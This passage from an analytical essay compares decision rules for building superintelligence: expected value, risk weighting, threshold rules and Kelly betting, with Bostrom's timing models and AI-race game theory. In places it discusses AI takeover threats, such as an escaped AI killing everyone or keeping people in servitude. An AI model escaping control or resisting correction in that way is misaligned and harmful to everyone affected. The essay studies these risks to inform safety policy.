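A human-inspired AI comes out about 9% worse, mainly because people might run enormous numbers of simulations for pleasure or interest, some of which would contain horrific experiences. According to Vinding, Tomasik's overall judgement leans very slightly the other way, with a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Both results are close to even, and they concern only suffering. Someone who also values happiness and human survival has much stronger reasons to want people to stay in control.

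The people in control may also take greater risks because they are aiming for utopia. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a cosmos full of blissful AIs. This danger comes from how valuable that future seems to them, and it would exist even if the AI's goals contained no errors.

Vinding thinks preventing horrific futures is about equally urgent whether AI or humans are in control, and that work aimed directly at the worst cases is probably more valuable than campaigning for a pause. Tomasik suggests choosing designs that would do less harm if control failed. An escaped AI whose goal was to eliminate cancer might kill everyone, but it would have less reason to spread through the galaxies than one whose goal was to create as much of something as possible. Tomasik mainly wants to prevent suffering, so he would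 vastly prefer the cancer AI's failure, though it would still be doom.

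## When does a riskier method make sense?

An AI design that would do less harm if it failed may also be less likely to lead to utopia. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to choose that design, because they follow different decision rules, which are ways of turning probabilities and values into a choice.

The most common rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. In the invented example with three options, the chances of utopia and doom are 1% and 5% without superintelligence, 40% and 40% if people build it in a hurry, and 60% and 15% if they build it carefully. If utopia is again worth +1, a middle outcome 0 and doom −1, the expected values are −0.04, 0 and 0.45.

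Careful building has by far the highest expected value, and even hurried building is slightly better than not building. Hurried building is worse than careful building under any sensible rule, because it has a lower chance of utopia and a higher chance of doom. A riskier method makes sense only if it also raises the chance of utopia. Careful building does so compared with the restrictive method from the earlier example, which has a 30% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of doom. It adds 30 points of utopia and only 5 points of doom, so its expected value is 0.45 rather than 0.20.

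These results depend on doom being only as bad as utopia is good. If doom were worth −d, careful building would be worth 0.60 − 0.15d and no superintelligence 0.01 − 0.05d, so careful building would be better only if d were below 5.9. Hurried building would be worse than no superintelligence if d were above about 1.1. In this example, someone who thinks doom is ten times as bad as utopia is good should oppose building superintelligence, even if they don't dislike risk itself.

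### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Risk aversion can be a separate reason for caution, even for people who think utopia and doom are equally extreme. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

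A defender of expected value might suspect that Sheila doesn't really value 100 birds twice as much as 50. That can't explain every case of caution. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes a famous pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is the value of a prize, and nothing is worth zero, the first preference requires

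0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million)

and the second requires the opposite. No way of valuing money makes both choices maximise expected value. Some defenders of the standard rule reply that the outcomes include more than money, such as the regret of losing a guaranteed million.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule, risk-weighted expected utility, that allows both preferences. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In the three-option example, the worst outcome is −1, avoiding doom adds 1, and reaching utopia adds another 1, so

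value = −1 + r(chance of avoiding doom) + r(chance of utopia)

Here r is a function that turns probabilities into weights. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. For a risk-averse person, r(p) might be p², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%. Sheila would then value the gamble on 100 birds at 25, so she would take the guaranteed 49.

With p² as the weight, the three options come out as follows.

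| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Careful building | −1 + 0.85² + 0.60² | 0.08 |
| No superintelligence | −1 + 0.95² + 0.01² | −0.10 |
| Hurried building | −1 + 0.60² + 0.40² | −0.48 |

Careful building still ranks first, but hurried building has dropped from second place to last. Very slight risk aversion, a weight of p¹·¹, is enough to cause that drop. With p³, careful building loses first place too.

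| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | −1 + 0.95³ + 0.01³ | −0.14 |
| Careful building | −1 + 0.85³ + 0.60³ | −0.17 |
| Hurried building | −1 + 0.60³ + 0.40³ | −0.72 |

Both tables use the same probabilities and outcome values. The ranking changes because cubing shrinks a middling probability much more than a high one. The case for not building depends almost entirely on its 95% chance of avoiding doom, which still counts as 86% after cubing. Careful building is attractive largely because of its 60% chance of utopia, and that counts as 22%.

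A weight of p³ implies a lot of risk aversion. In a 50–50 gamble, it makes the worse half of the outcomes count seven times as much as the better half, compared with three times for p². Mogensen quotes Buchak's suggestion that five times is close to the limit of what is reasonable, which corresponds to a power of about 2.6. In this example, careful building stays ahead until the power reaches about 2.8, so someone would have to be slightly more risk-averse than Buchak's limit to reject it.

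Slightly different invented numbers would change that conclusion. If careful building offered a 50% chance of utopia and a 25% chance of doom, its expected value would still be 0.25, above −0.04. But with p² its value would be −0.19, and not building would be better. So a moderately risk-averse government and a risk-neutral one could accept the same forecast and make opposite decisions, and more research on AI wouldn't settle their disagreement.

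Risk aversion also weakens the argument that a tiny chance of the best future can outweigh a guarantee of a merely good one. *Good v. Optimal Futures* applies that argument to chances as small as one in a trillion. If a chance p is weighted as p², one in a trillion counts as one in a trillion trillion, so the best future would have to be a trillion times more valuable than the original argument requires.

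### When only crossing a line counts

A football team that is losing by one goal in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward to help it equalize. This makes another goal for the opponents more likely, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. A team that is winning by one goal defends instead. Both teams care only about whether they win, draw or lose, not by how many goals.

Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe works in the same way, because every future on the same side of the line counts equally. If a normal curve describes how good the future will be, and success means finishing above zero, the chances of success are:

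| Average | Standard deviation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 84% |
| +1 | 2 | 69% |
| −1 | 1 | 16% |
| −1 | 2 | 31% |

In each pair, doubling the standard deviation halves the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and the line. This makes failure more likely if the average outcome is a success, and success more likely if the average outcome is a failure. So someone who cares only about which side of the line the outcome falls on should avoid variance in the first case and seek it in the second.

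A desperate person might even accept a worse average for a better chance of success. With an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 3, the chance of success is 25%, compared with 16% for an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.

This may explain some disagreements between people with the same goal. Someone who thinks humanity will probably survive AI has reason to prefer steady work that avoids making things worse, while a person who considers doom nearly certain has reason to try things that will probably fail or backfire. In *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy*, Ngo describes a public discussion with Ben Pace in which Ngo was optimistic about people going into AI policy and Pace was pessimistic. They traced their disagreement to broader questions about how people have an impact, but disagreeing about whether humanity will probably survive AI could produce a similar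 split.

### Should pessimists take desperate measures?

The arithmetic of the threshold rule is sound, but it gives pessimists much less licence than it seems to. To begin with, they may be wrong about the average. If the average is really −1, doubling the standard deviation adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, and if it is really +1, the same change removes 15 points. Someone choosing between these two possibilities should therefore take the bold course only if they are more than 50% sure of the pessimistic one. At 60%, the expected gain is

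0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15 = 3 points

which is small enough for a modest side effect to cancel.

Results below the line also differ in how bad they are. In the earlier model, doom was anything below −3. With an average of −1, doubling the standard deviation raises the chance of doom from 2.3% to 15.9%. The bold plan doubles the chance of a result above zero, but it also turns many disappointing futures into disastrous ones. In a football league, a heavy defeat counts as one loss, just as a narrow one does, but people living in a future care a great deal whether it is mediocre or dreadful. Even someone who draws the line at extinction has to consider futures that would be worse than extinction.

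A bold act can spoil other people's chances as well. Suppose ten groups are independently working on ways to prevent doom, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Now suppose one group finds a drastic plan that has a 20% chance of working but whose failure would cause so much distrust that nobody else could succeed. The plan would halve the overall chance of survival, but it would seem to quadruple it to a group that considers only its own work. The less a group knows about what others are doing, the easier this mistake is to make.

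Yudkowsky has warned against such mistakes. On April Fools' Day 2022, he published a mostly serious essay announcing a new "Death With Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argued that humanity was very likely doomed and suggested that people should aim to raise the log odds of survival, which he called dying with more dignity.

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. If they are 1 to 1,000, doubling them raises the probability only from about 0.1% to 0.2%. But on a logarithmic scale every doubling counts equally, and ten doublings would bring the odds to 1,024 to 1,000, slightly better than even. A pessimist can therefore see value in modest, sensible work without believing that any single project will save the world.

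That matters because people who need to believe in a rescue may start making convenient assumptions. In the comments under *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay says that people imagine they live in a world where their plan could work, and that after doing this a couple of times they are living in a fantasy. If a plan relies on three lucky breaks, each with a 10% chance, it works in only one world in a thousand, and its supporters may harm their prospects in the other 999. The same reader thinks Yudkowsky is warning that people facing doom look for extreme strategies that don't solve the problem and make it harder for everyone to cooperate.

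*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* agrees with Yudkowsky about strategy but calls talk of dying demotivating. It suggests "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player, and a good player plans for drawing it, even if that is unlikely. The post also rejects crazy or violent plans, on the grounds that most are stupid and wouldn't work.

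Several readers thought the metaphor might encourage such plans anyway. A card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. One reader pointed out that the situation might turn out less bad than it looked, and then almost any desperate move would be worse than ordinary good play. Another noted that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a message that inspires many good plans could still do harm overall if it persuades a few people that dangerous ones are necessary. The post's author replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo. That is only partly reassuring, since more capable AI could make up for their incompetence.

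People can be pessimistic about alignment without resorting to desperate acts. Harlan (2024) reports in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the institute had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time, so it made public communication and policy change its top priority while continuing to support some technical research.

### Can caution favour extinction?

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and improving the lives people will lead in it. Longtermists usually argue for this by comparing expected values. Pettigrew argues that if longtermists used a risk-averse rule instead, they might have to conclude that people should hasten human extinction.

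The argument uses four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, and a long future lasts a billion years with ten billion people alive at any time.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | about 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

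A donor can keep their money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, would increase it by the same amount. The chances of the other futures would rise or fall in proportion. Because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, a donation to the Happy Future Fund would raise expected value by about a billion units.

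Pettigrew then uses a weight of p¹·⁵, which is milder than the p² that favoured careful building. The long happy future gets a weight of

(10⁻⁵)¹·⁵ ≈ 0.3 × 10⁻⁷

and the long miserable future gets a weight of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹·⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Misery now counts almost five times as much as happiness, although it is 100 times less likely. The middling future has too little value to make up the difference, so humanity's survival has a negative expected value. Extinction's value is close to zero, which is better, so the Quiet End Foundation comes out as the best choice.

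This happens only because extinction is in the middle of the scale. If extinction were the worst possible outcome, moving probability from extinction to any other future would be an improvement however risk-averse someone was, because it could only raise the chance of doing better than the worst. Suppose a civilisation has a 70% chance of a utopia worth +1. If the alternative is a dystopia worth −1, the value of the gamble with a weight of p² is

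−1 + 2 × 0.7² = −0.02

so certain extinction, worth 0, would be very slightly better. If the alternative is extinction itself, the value is 0.7² = 0.49, and the gamble is clearly worth taking. Risk aversion therefore pushes people away from whatever they put at the bottom. In the three-option example, that was doom, so more caution meant less willingness to build superintelligence. For someone whose greatest fear is a future of endless misery, the same caution can make extinction look like an escape.

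Pettigrew's second argument is meant to apply to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. The leader of eight roped hikers must decide whether to continue towards a summit, and a fall would badly injure everyone. Five of the hikers would accept the risk and three would not, but the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that people who make dangerous choices for others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. By this argument, anyone whose decisions affect humanity's future should be cautious on their behalf.

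Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation of the hikers case. People may have a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. Such a duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk.

Deferring to future people raises another difficulty, because today's choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later who is certain to be fairly satisfied. The first child would grow up cautious and the second risk-loving, so whichever child is born, that child's attitude to risk would have favoured having the other. Mogensen adds that it makes no sense to calculate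 how good a gamble is for a person who would exist in only some of its outcomes, because that person has no level of well-being in the others.

These replies weaken the second argument but not the first, since a donor who is personally risk-averse doesn't need to defer to anyone. The best reply to the first is that someone who wants to make a miserable future less likely can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it makes happy or middling futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Yudkowsky's proposal to keep AI designs far from fates worse than death is one attempt to make misery less likely.

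A real organisation also could not bring about the painless end that the Quiet End Foundation promises. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children. The other routes include war, engineered diseases and a reckless race to build AI, any of which could lead to a miserable future instead of extinction.

The conclusion also depends on some very uncertain numbers. According to Pettigrew, the result for p¹·⁵ reverses if things like art and knowledge make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. It also reverses if the chance of a long miserable future is one in a billion instead of one in ten million, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. Changing the chance of extinction makes no difference, though, and a slightly more risk-averse person would need a much better happy future before changing their mind.

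Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction and is unsure what to conclude. Many people will take the result as a reason to reject the longtermists' way of measuring value. Others may take it as a reason to reject risk-weighted utility, which has another odd consequence. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe two planets with a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. With a weight of p², neither planet is worth the gamble. Humanity can end its own civilisation now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting might stop a second unacceptable gamble, so it should be better. But if a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, acting now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting scores lower because it adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, that takes more weight from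 the best outcome than from the worst.

### Betting everything at once

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Scott Alexander makes a different argument for caution, using a rule that gamblers and investors follow. He was responding to Aaronson, who had compared opponents of AI with the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Those activists felt sure they were protecting the world, but they made nuclear power expensive, which increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels. Alexander agrees about nuclear power and thinks science and technology are excellent bets in general, but he objects to the size of the stake with AI.

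Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet on a coin flip once a day, with a 75% chance of doubling the stake and a 25% chance of losing it. Betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth, which grows by 50% with every bet and reaches about $7,600 after five. But by then the gambler has a 76% chance of having lost everything. After 50 bets, ruin is almost certain, and the average comes entirely from the tiny chance of winning every bet.

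The Kelly criterion is to bet the fraction of one's money that gives the fastest long-run growth. If the fraction is f, a win multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the aim is to maximise

0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f)

The maximum is at f = 0.5, so the gambler should bet half each time. Someone who did this and won 15 bets out of 20, the average number, would turn $1,000 into about $13,700. Someone who bet everything each time would need to win all 20 to have any money left, which has about a 0.3% chance of happening.

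Alexander compares most technologies to bets of less than everything. Leaded petrol and the drug thalidomide did great harm, but society mostly recovered and went on to benefit from other inventions. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, the likely result would be some accidents and a great deal of prosperity. If they tried ten technologies like AI at the same odds, and each failure killed everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be

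0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The even odds are only an illustration, and a much lower p(doom) would give a much better chance of survival. With the 15% chance of doom from careful building, humanity would have about a 20% chance of surviving ten such gambles. It may also face only one, if the first successful superintelligence makes later ones safer. That would remove the danger of repeated gambles, though a single loss would still be final.

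The Kelly criterion also depends on a judgement about how much extra wealth is worth. It maximises the average logarithm of wealth, so it suits someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. A gambler who valued every extra dollar equally should bet everything each time, however likely ruin became. If doom leaves nothing, a strict version of the rule also can't rank the three options. Each carries some chance of doom, including 5% if nobody builds superintelligence, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so all three score minus infinity.

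The rule gives an answer only if doom leaves some of humanity's prospects intact, and whether careful building beats not building depends on how much is left. Suppose a middle outcome leaves those prospects unchanged, utopia multiplies them by ten, and doom reduces them to a thousandth. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, utopia is worth +1 and doom −3, so careful building scores 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, against −0.14 for not building superintelligence and −0.80 for hurried building. If doom leaves only a millionth, it is worth −6, and careful building falls to −0.30, just below the −0.29 for not building.

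Alexander calls a world that never tried to build AI depressing, and he doesn't conclude that people should never build it. His argument is strongest against methods that risk everything in a single step. Developers who train a weak system, find that it misbehaves and shut it down have lost little and can try again. But if a company gives a superintelligence lasting control before anyone has shown that it can be corrected, the company can't try again if things go wrong.

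## When is it worth waiting for a safer method, and can rivals wait?

A safer method is often slower, because finding out whether people can correct a powerful AI may take months or years. But while developers wait, people keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and a less careful rival may build one first.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on the about 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. The surgery could kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and hope to live that long.

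### Expected years of life

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which is about 0.07% a year and gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching lengthens expected life when

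(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below about 97%.

A more general version allows for the quality of life. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. If the risk stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by it, so a risk of 1/40 a year gives 40 years. Let q₀ be how good a year of life is without superintelligence and q₁ how good it is after a successful launch. Launching is then worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ and never launching is worth q₀/m₀, so launching is better when

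x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life became twice as good, the limit on x would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life matters much more. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. So the 97% figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing and that nothing else would.

### How long to wait

People don't have to choose between now and never, because they could launch later at a lower risk. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while ordinary deaths continue. Expected life is longest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

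(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). If the risk is already below that level, they should launch at once. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
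| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

An early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, and if it is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk. A long wait makes sense only between these extremes, and even then the best moment to launch for people alive today may be very dangerous. With progress of 10% a year, that moment comes while there is still almost a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

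Bostrom tries several changes to the model. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before it, distant centuries lose most of their value, and the wait increases from 9.4 years to 11.3. Risk aversion about length of life also lengthens the wait, though not dramatically at the level he considers typical.

A more important change is to let the speed of safety research vary. Until a system is ready to launch, researchers have to study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its help. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research then advances very rapidly for weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, and eventually has diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. In some, developers should also hurry through the earlier period to reach that point sooner.

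Developers could also use test results to decide when to end the pause. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass three such tests 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 51% of the time, so three passes would barely distinguish them. The tests are much better at identifying systems that would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

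### Whose lives count?

These models count only people alive now, so they treat the loss from everyone dying as those people's remaining years and leave out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this statement "a kind of deniability clause". Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies, but policymakers may still treat the results as advice. In some cases, the best option in the model is to launch immediately despite a 95% risk of doom. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions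 consent.

The point about consent seriously weakens the surgery analogy. A patient decides about their own operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including people who had refused. People's interests also differ. In Bostrom's own analysis, someone who is old, ill or poor has more to gain from an early launch than someone who is young and comfortable.

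Readers who debated the paper with Bostrom online raised similar objections. One pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. Another argued that the paper's assumptions settle the answer in advance, because if only the lifespans of living people matter, and only AI can extend them, humanity should obviously gamble almost everything on AI.

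Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this moral view as a whole but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future, and that he had worked out in earlier papers what follows if future people count fully. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity goes extinct. That seems right. Bostrom has good reason to study the narrow view, but the 97% limit applies only to people who hold it.

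Two other objections apply even if only living people matter. One is that an AI could do worse than kill everyone. Suppose a launch carried a 1% chance of 1,400 years of servitude, with each year 100 times as bad as an ordinary year is good. The expected loss would be

0.01 × 1,400 × 100 = 1,400 years

which would cancel the whole benefit of a successful launch. The other objection is that medical research might extend life without superintelligence. If it raised life expectancy to 700 years, the limit on x would fall from 97% to 50%. Bostrom agreed that progress of this kind would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far.

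### Waiting for humanity's sake

Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should be much more patient. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that compares the risk of launching with the risk that humanity goes extinct from other causes while it waits. Binder's rule is to wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the rate of extinction risk from those other causes. For example, if they have a 0.1% chance per year of ending humanity, people should keep waiting as long as another year of research would raise the chance of a successful launch by more than 0.1% of its current value.

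If research cuts the risk of launching by 10% a year, this means launching when the risk reaches about 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. Starting from a 50% risk, that takes about 38 years instead of nine. The answers differ because individuals die at a rate of about 2.5% a year, while humanity as a whole doesn't.

Binder's model also suggests that selfish decision-makers will take too much risk. A government that saw a 1% chance per year of its own destruction would launch once the risk from launching fell to about 9%. Safety research could then backfire. If a new technique cut the risk from 12% to 5%, the government would launch, although humanity would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 1%.

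### Growth and the value of extra wealth

Economists often measure the benefit of AI by how much richer it makes people. According to Bostrom, the economist Charles Jones did this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

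For example, suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units to both Ann and Ben. If their incomes become c times as large, a year is worth 6 + ln(c) to Ann and 7 − 1/c to Ben. More money always makes a year better for Ann, though by less and less, but it can never make a year worth more than 7 to Ben. Ann would accept a 28% risk of immediate extinction to become ten times richer, and Ben would accept 13%. To become a million times richer, Ann would accept 70%, but Ben only 14%.

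The hope of a much longer life makes a big gamble attractive to people like Ben, while wealth adds little. If AI made people ten times richer and also made their lives ten times as long, he would accept a 91% risk. Jones similarly found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI reduces mortality as well as increasing growth.

Counting only people alive today doesn't always favour haste. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual economic output per person, or $5,000 a year when spread over 20 years. During the Covid pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The case for spending heavily on safety is therefore strong even without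 appealing to future generations, provided the money reduces the risk.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

How long to wait depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator could still guarantee. The regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling. It also wants to meet a deadline, which limits how far development may fall behind its full-speed schedule, so that a rival doesn't overtake.

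Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, going from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows another 12 months, or 30 in total. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they used all the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months.

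That fits within the 30 months. But if research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take at least 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Unless the regulator can rule out such low productivity, it must either loosen the ceiling or extend the deadline.

Gan also describes a plan that would work if research were at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company would use all its computing power for safety research for the first year, then follow the original full-speed schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so the delay would give the company four times as much. It could then keep to the schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At the 69% level, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. But customers would get no service for 30 months, which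 few companies would accept voluntarily.

This plan puts the wait at the beginning, whereas Bostrom prefers to wait near the end because he expects research on the finished system to be more productive. Gan's company can't pause that late, because at full speed it would exceed the ceiling after about 13 months, and a later pause couldn't undo that. The choice between an early and a late wait depends largely on how well lessons from today's systems apply to much stronger ones.

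### When a rival may go first

In all these models, a single decision-maker controls the timing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals racing to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI worth V costs I to launch and has a probability π of being safe. If it is safe, the rival that launched it, called the leader, gets most of the value, and a share S goes to the follower. If it isn't safe, both suffer a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

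leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0. The AGI is worth 30, costs 8 to launch and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side 200. These numbers are invented. Then

leader: 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 − 8 = −24

follower: −0.2 × 200 = −40

If neither side launches, both get 0, so a side with no rival would not launch the AGI. But a side that expects its rival to launch has to choose between −24 and −40, so it will try to launch first.

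The expected loss from a catastrophe is 40 whether a side leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Going first is better than following whenever V is above

I/((1 − 2S)π) = 10

but launching has a positive expected value only when V is above

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π) = 60

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If D rose from 200 to 1,000, the range would grow from 10–60 to 10–260. Both sides would be just as willing to race if the catastrophe were worse, but there would be more situations where they raced even though both would be better off if nobody launched. A planner who added up the losses on both sides would launch only if V were above 110.

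The race gets worse if each side believes it is the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. If each thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, following is worth −60 and launching a completely worthless AGI is worth −48. Each side would therefore rather launch a worthless AGI than let the other go first, and this motive gets stronger the more it fears a catastrophe.

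This depends on what each side expects its rival to do if it waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival launches anyway. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, the choice would be between −24 and 0, and both sides should hold back. Tan contrasts the paper with an earlier model in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of going first.

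Tan suggests changing the payoffs. If a treaty gave the follower about 45% of the gains, going first would be attractive only when V was above 110, which is the planner's limit. A government could also make the leader liable for launching an unsafe AGI. The leader would have to pay a deposit before launch, because nobody could collect the money after a global catastrophe. Matching the planner's limit would take a liability of 400, twice one side's loss from the catastrophe, and no company or country could afford the real equivalent. A liability of 100 would still raise the value of V above which racing is worthwhile from 10 to 35, so neither side would launch the AGI worth 30.

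Inspections would help while both sides were far from finishing, since each could see that it had time to be careful. Near the end, inspections might lead a side that saw it was about to lose to rush out an unsafe system. Unfortunately, Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful at that same stage.

### Do rivals have to race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* (2025) before Tan's paper appeared, but they question two of Tan's assumptions, that the winner takes everything and that the rival will race regardless. They begin with the usual case for racing, in which one country has the payoffs below. Only the order of the numbers matters.

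| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the numbers. They reduce the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. These include preventive war and the misuse of AI that does exactly what its owner wants, neither of which alignment research would prevent. A race also makes safety research less useful, since there is little point in discovering that a system is dangerous if competition keeps everyone from stopping.

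They reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. The loser could steal the winning model, sabotage the winner's data centres, or be only slightly behind. In Tan's model too, racing becomes less attractive if the loser still benefits. If the follower could expect 40% of the gains, racing would be worthwhile only when V was above 50 instead of 10.

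| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is a weak result, because racing still never does worse than waiting in this table. Their case depends on a further claim, that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the country races, and will race with probability b if the country waits. Racing is then worth 1 and waiting is worth 3 × (1 − b), so waiting is better if b is below two-thirds. With the original payoffs, b would have to be below one-third.

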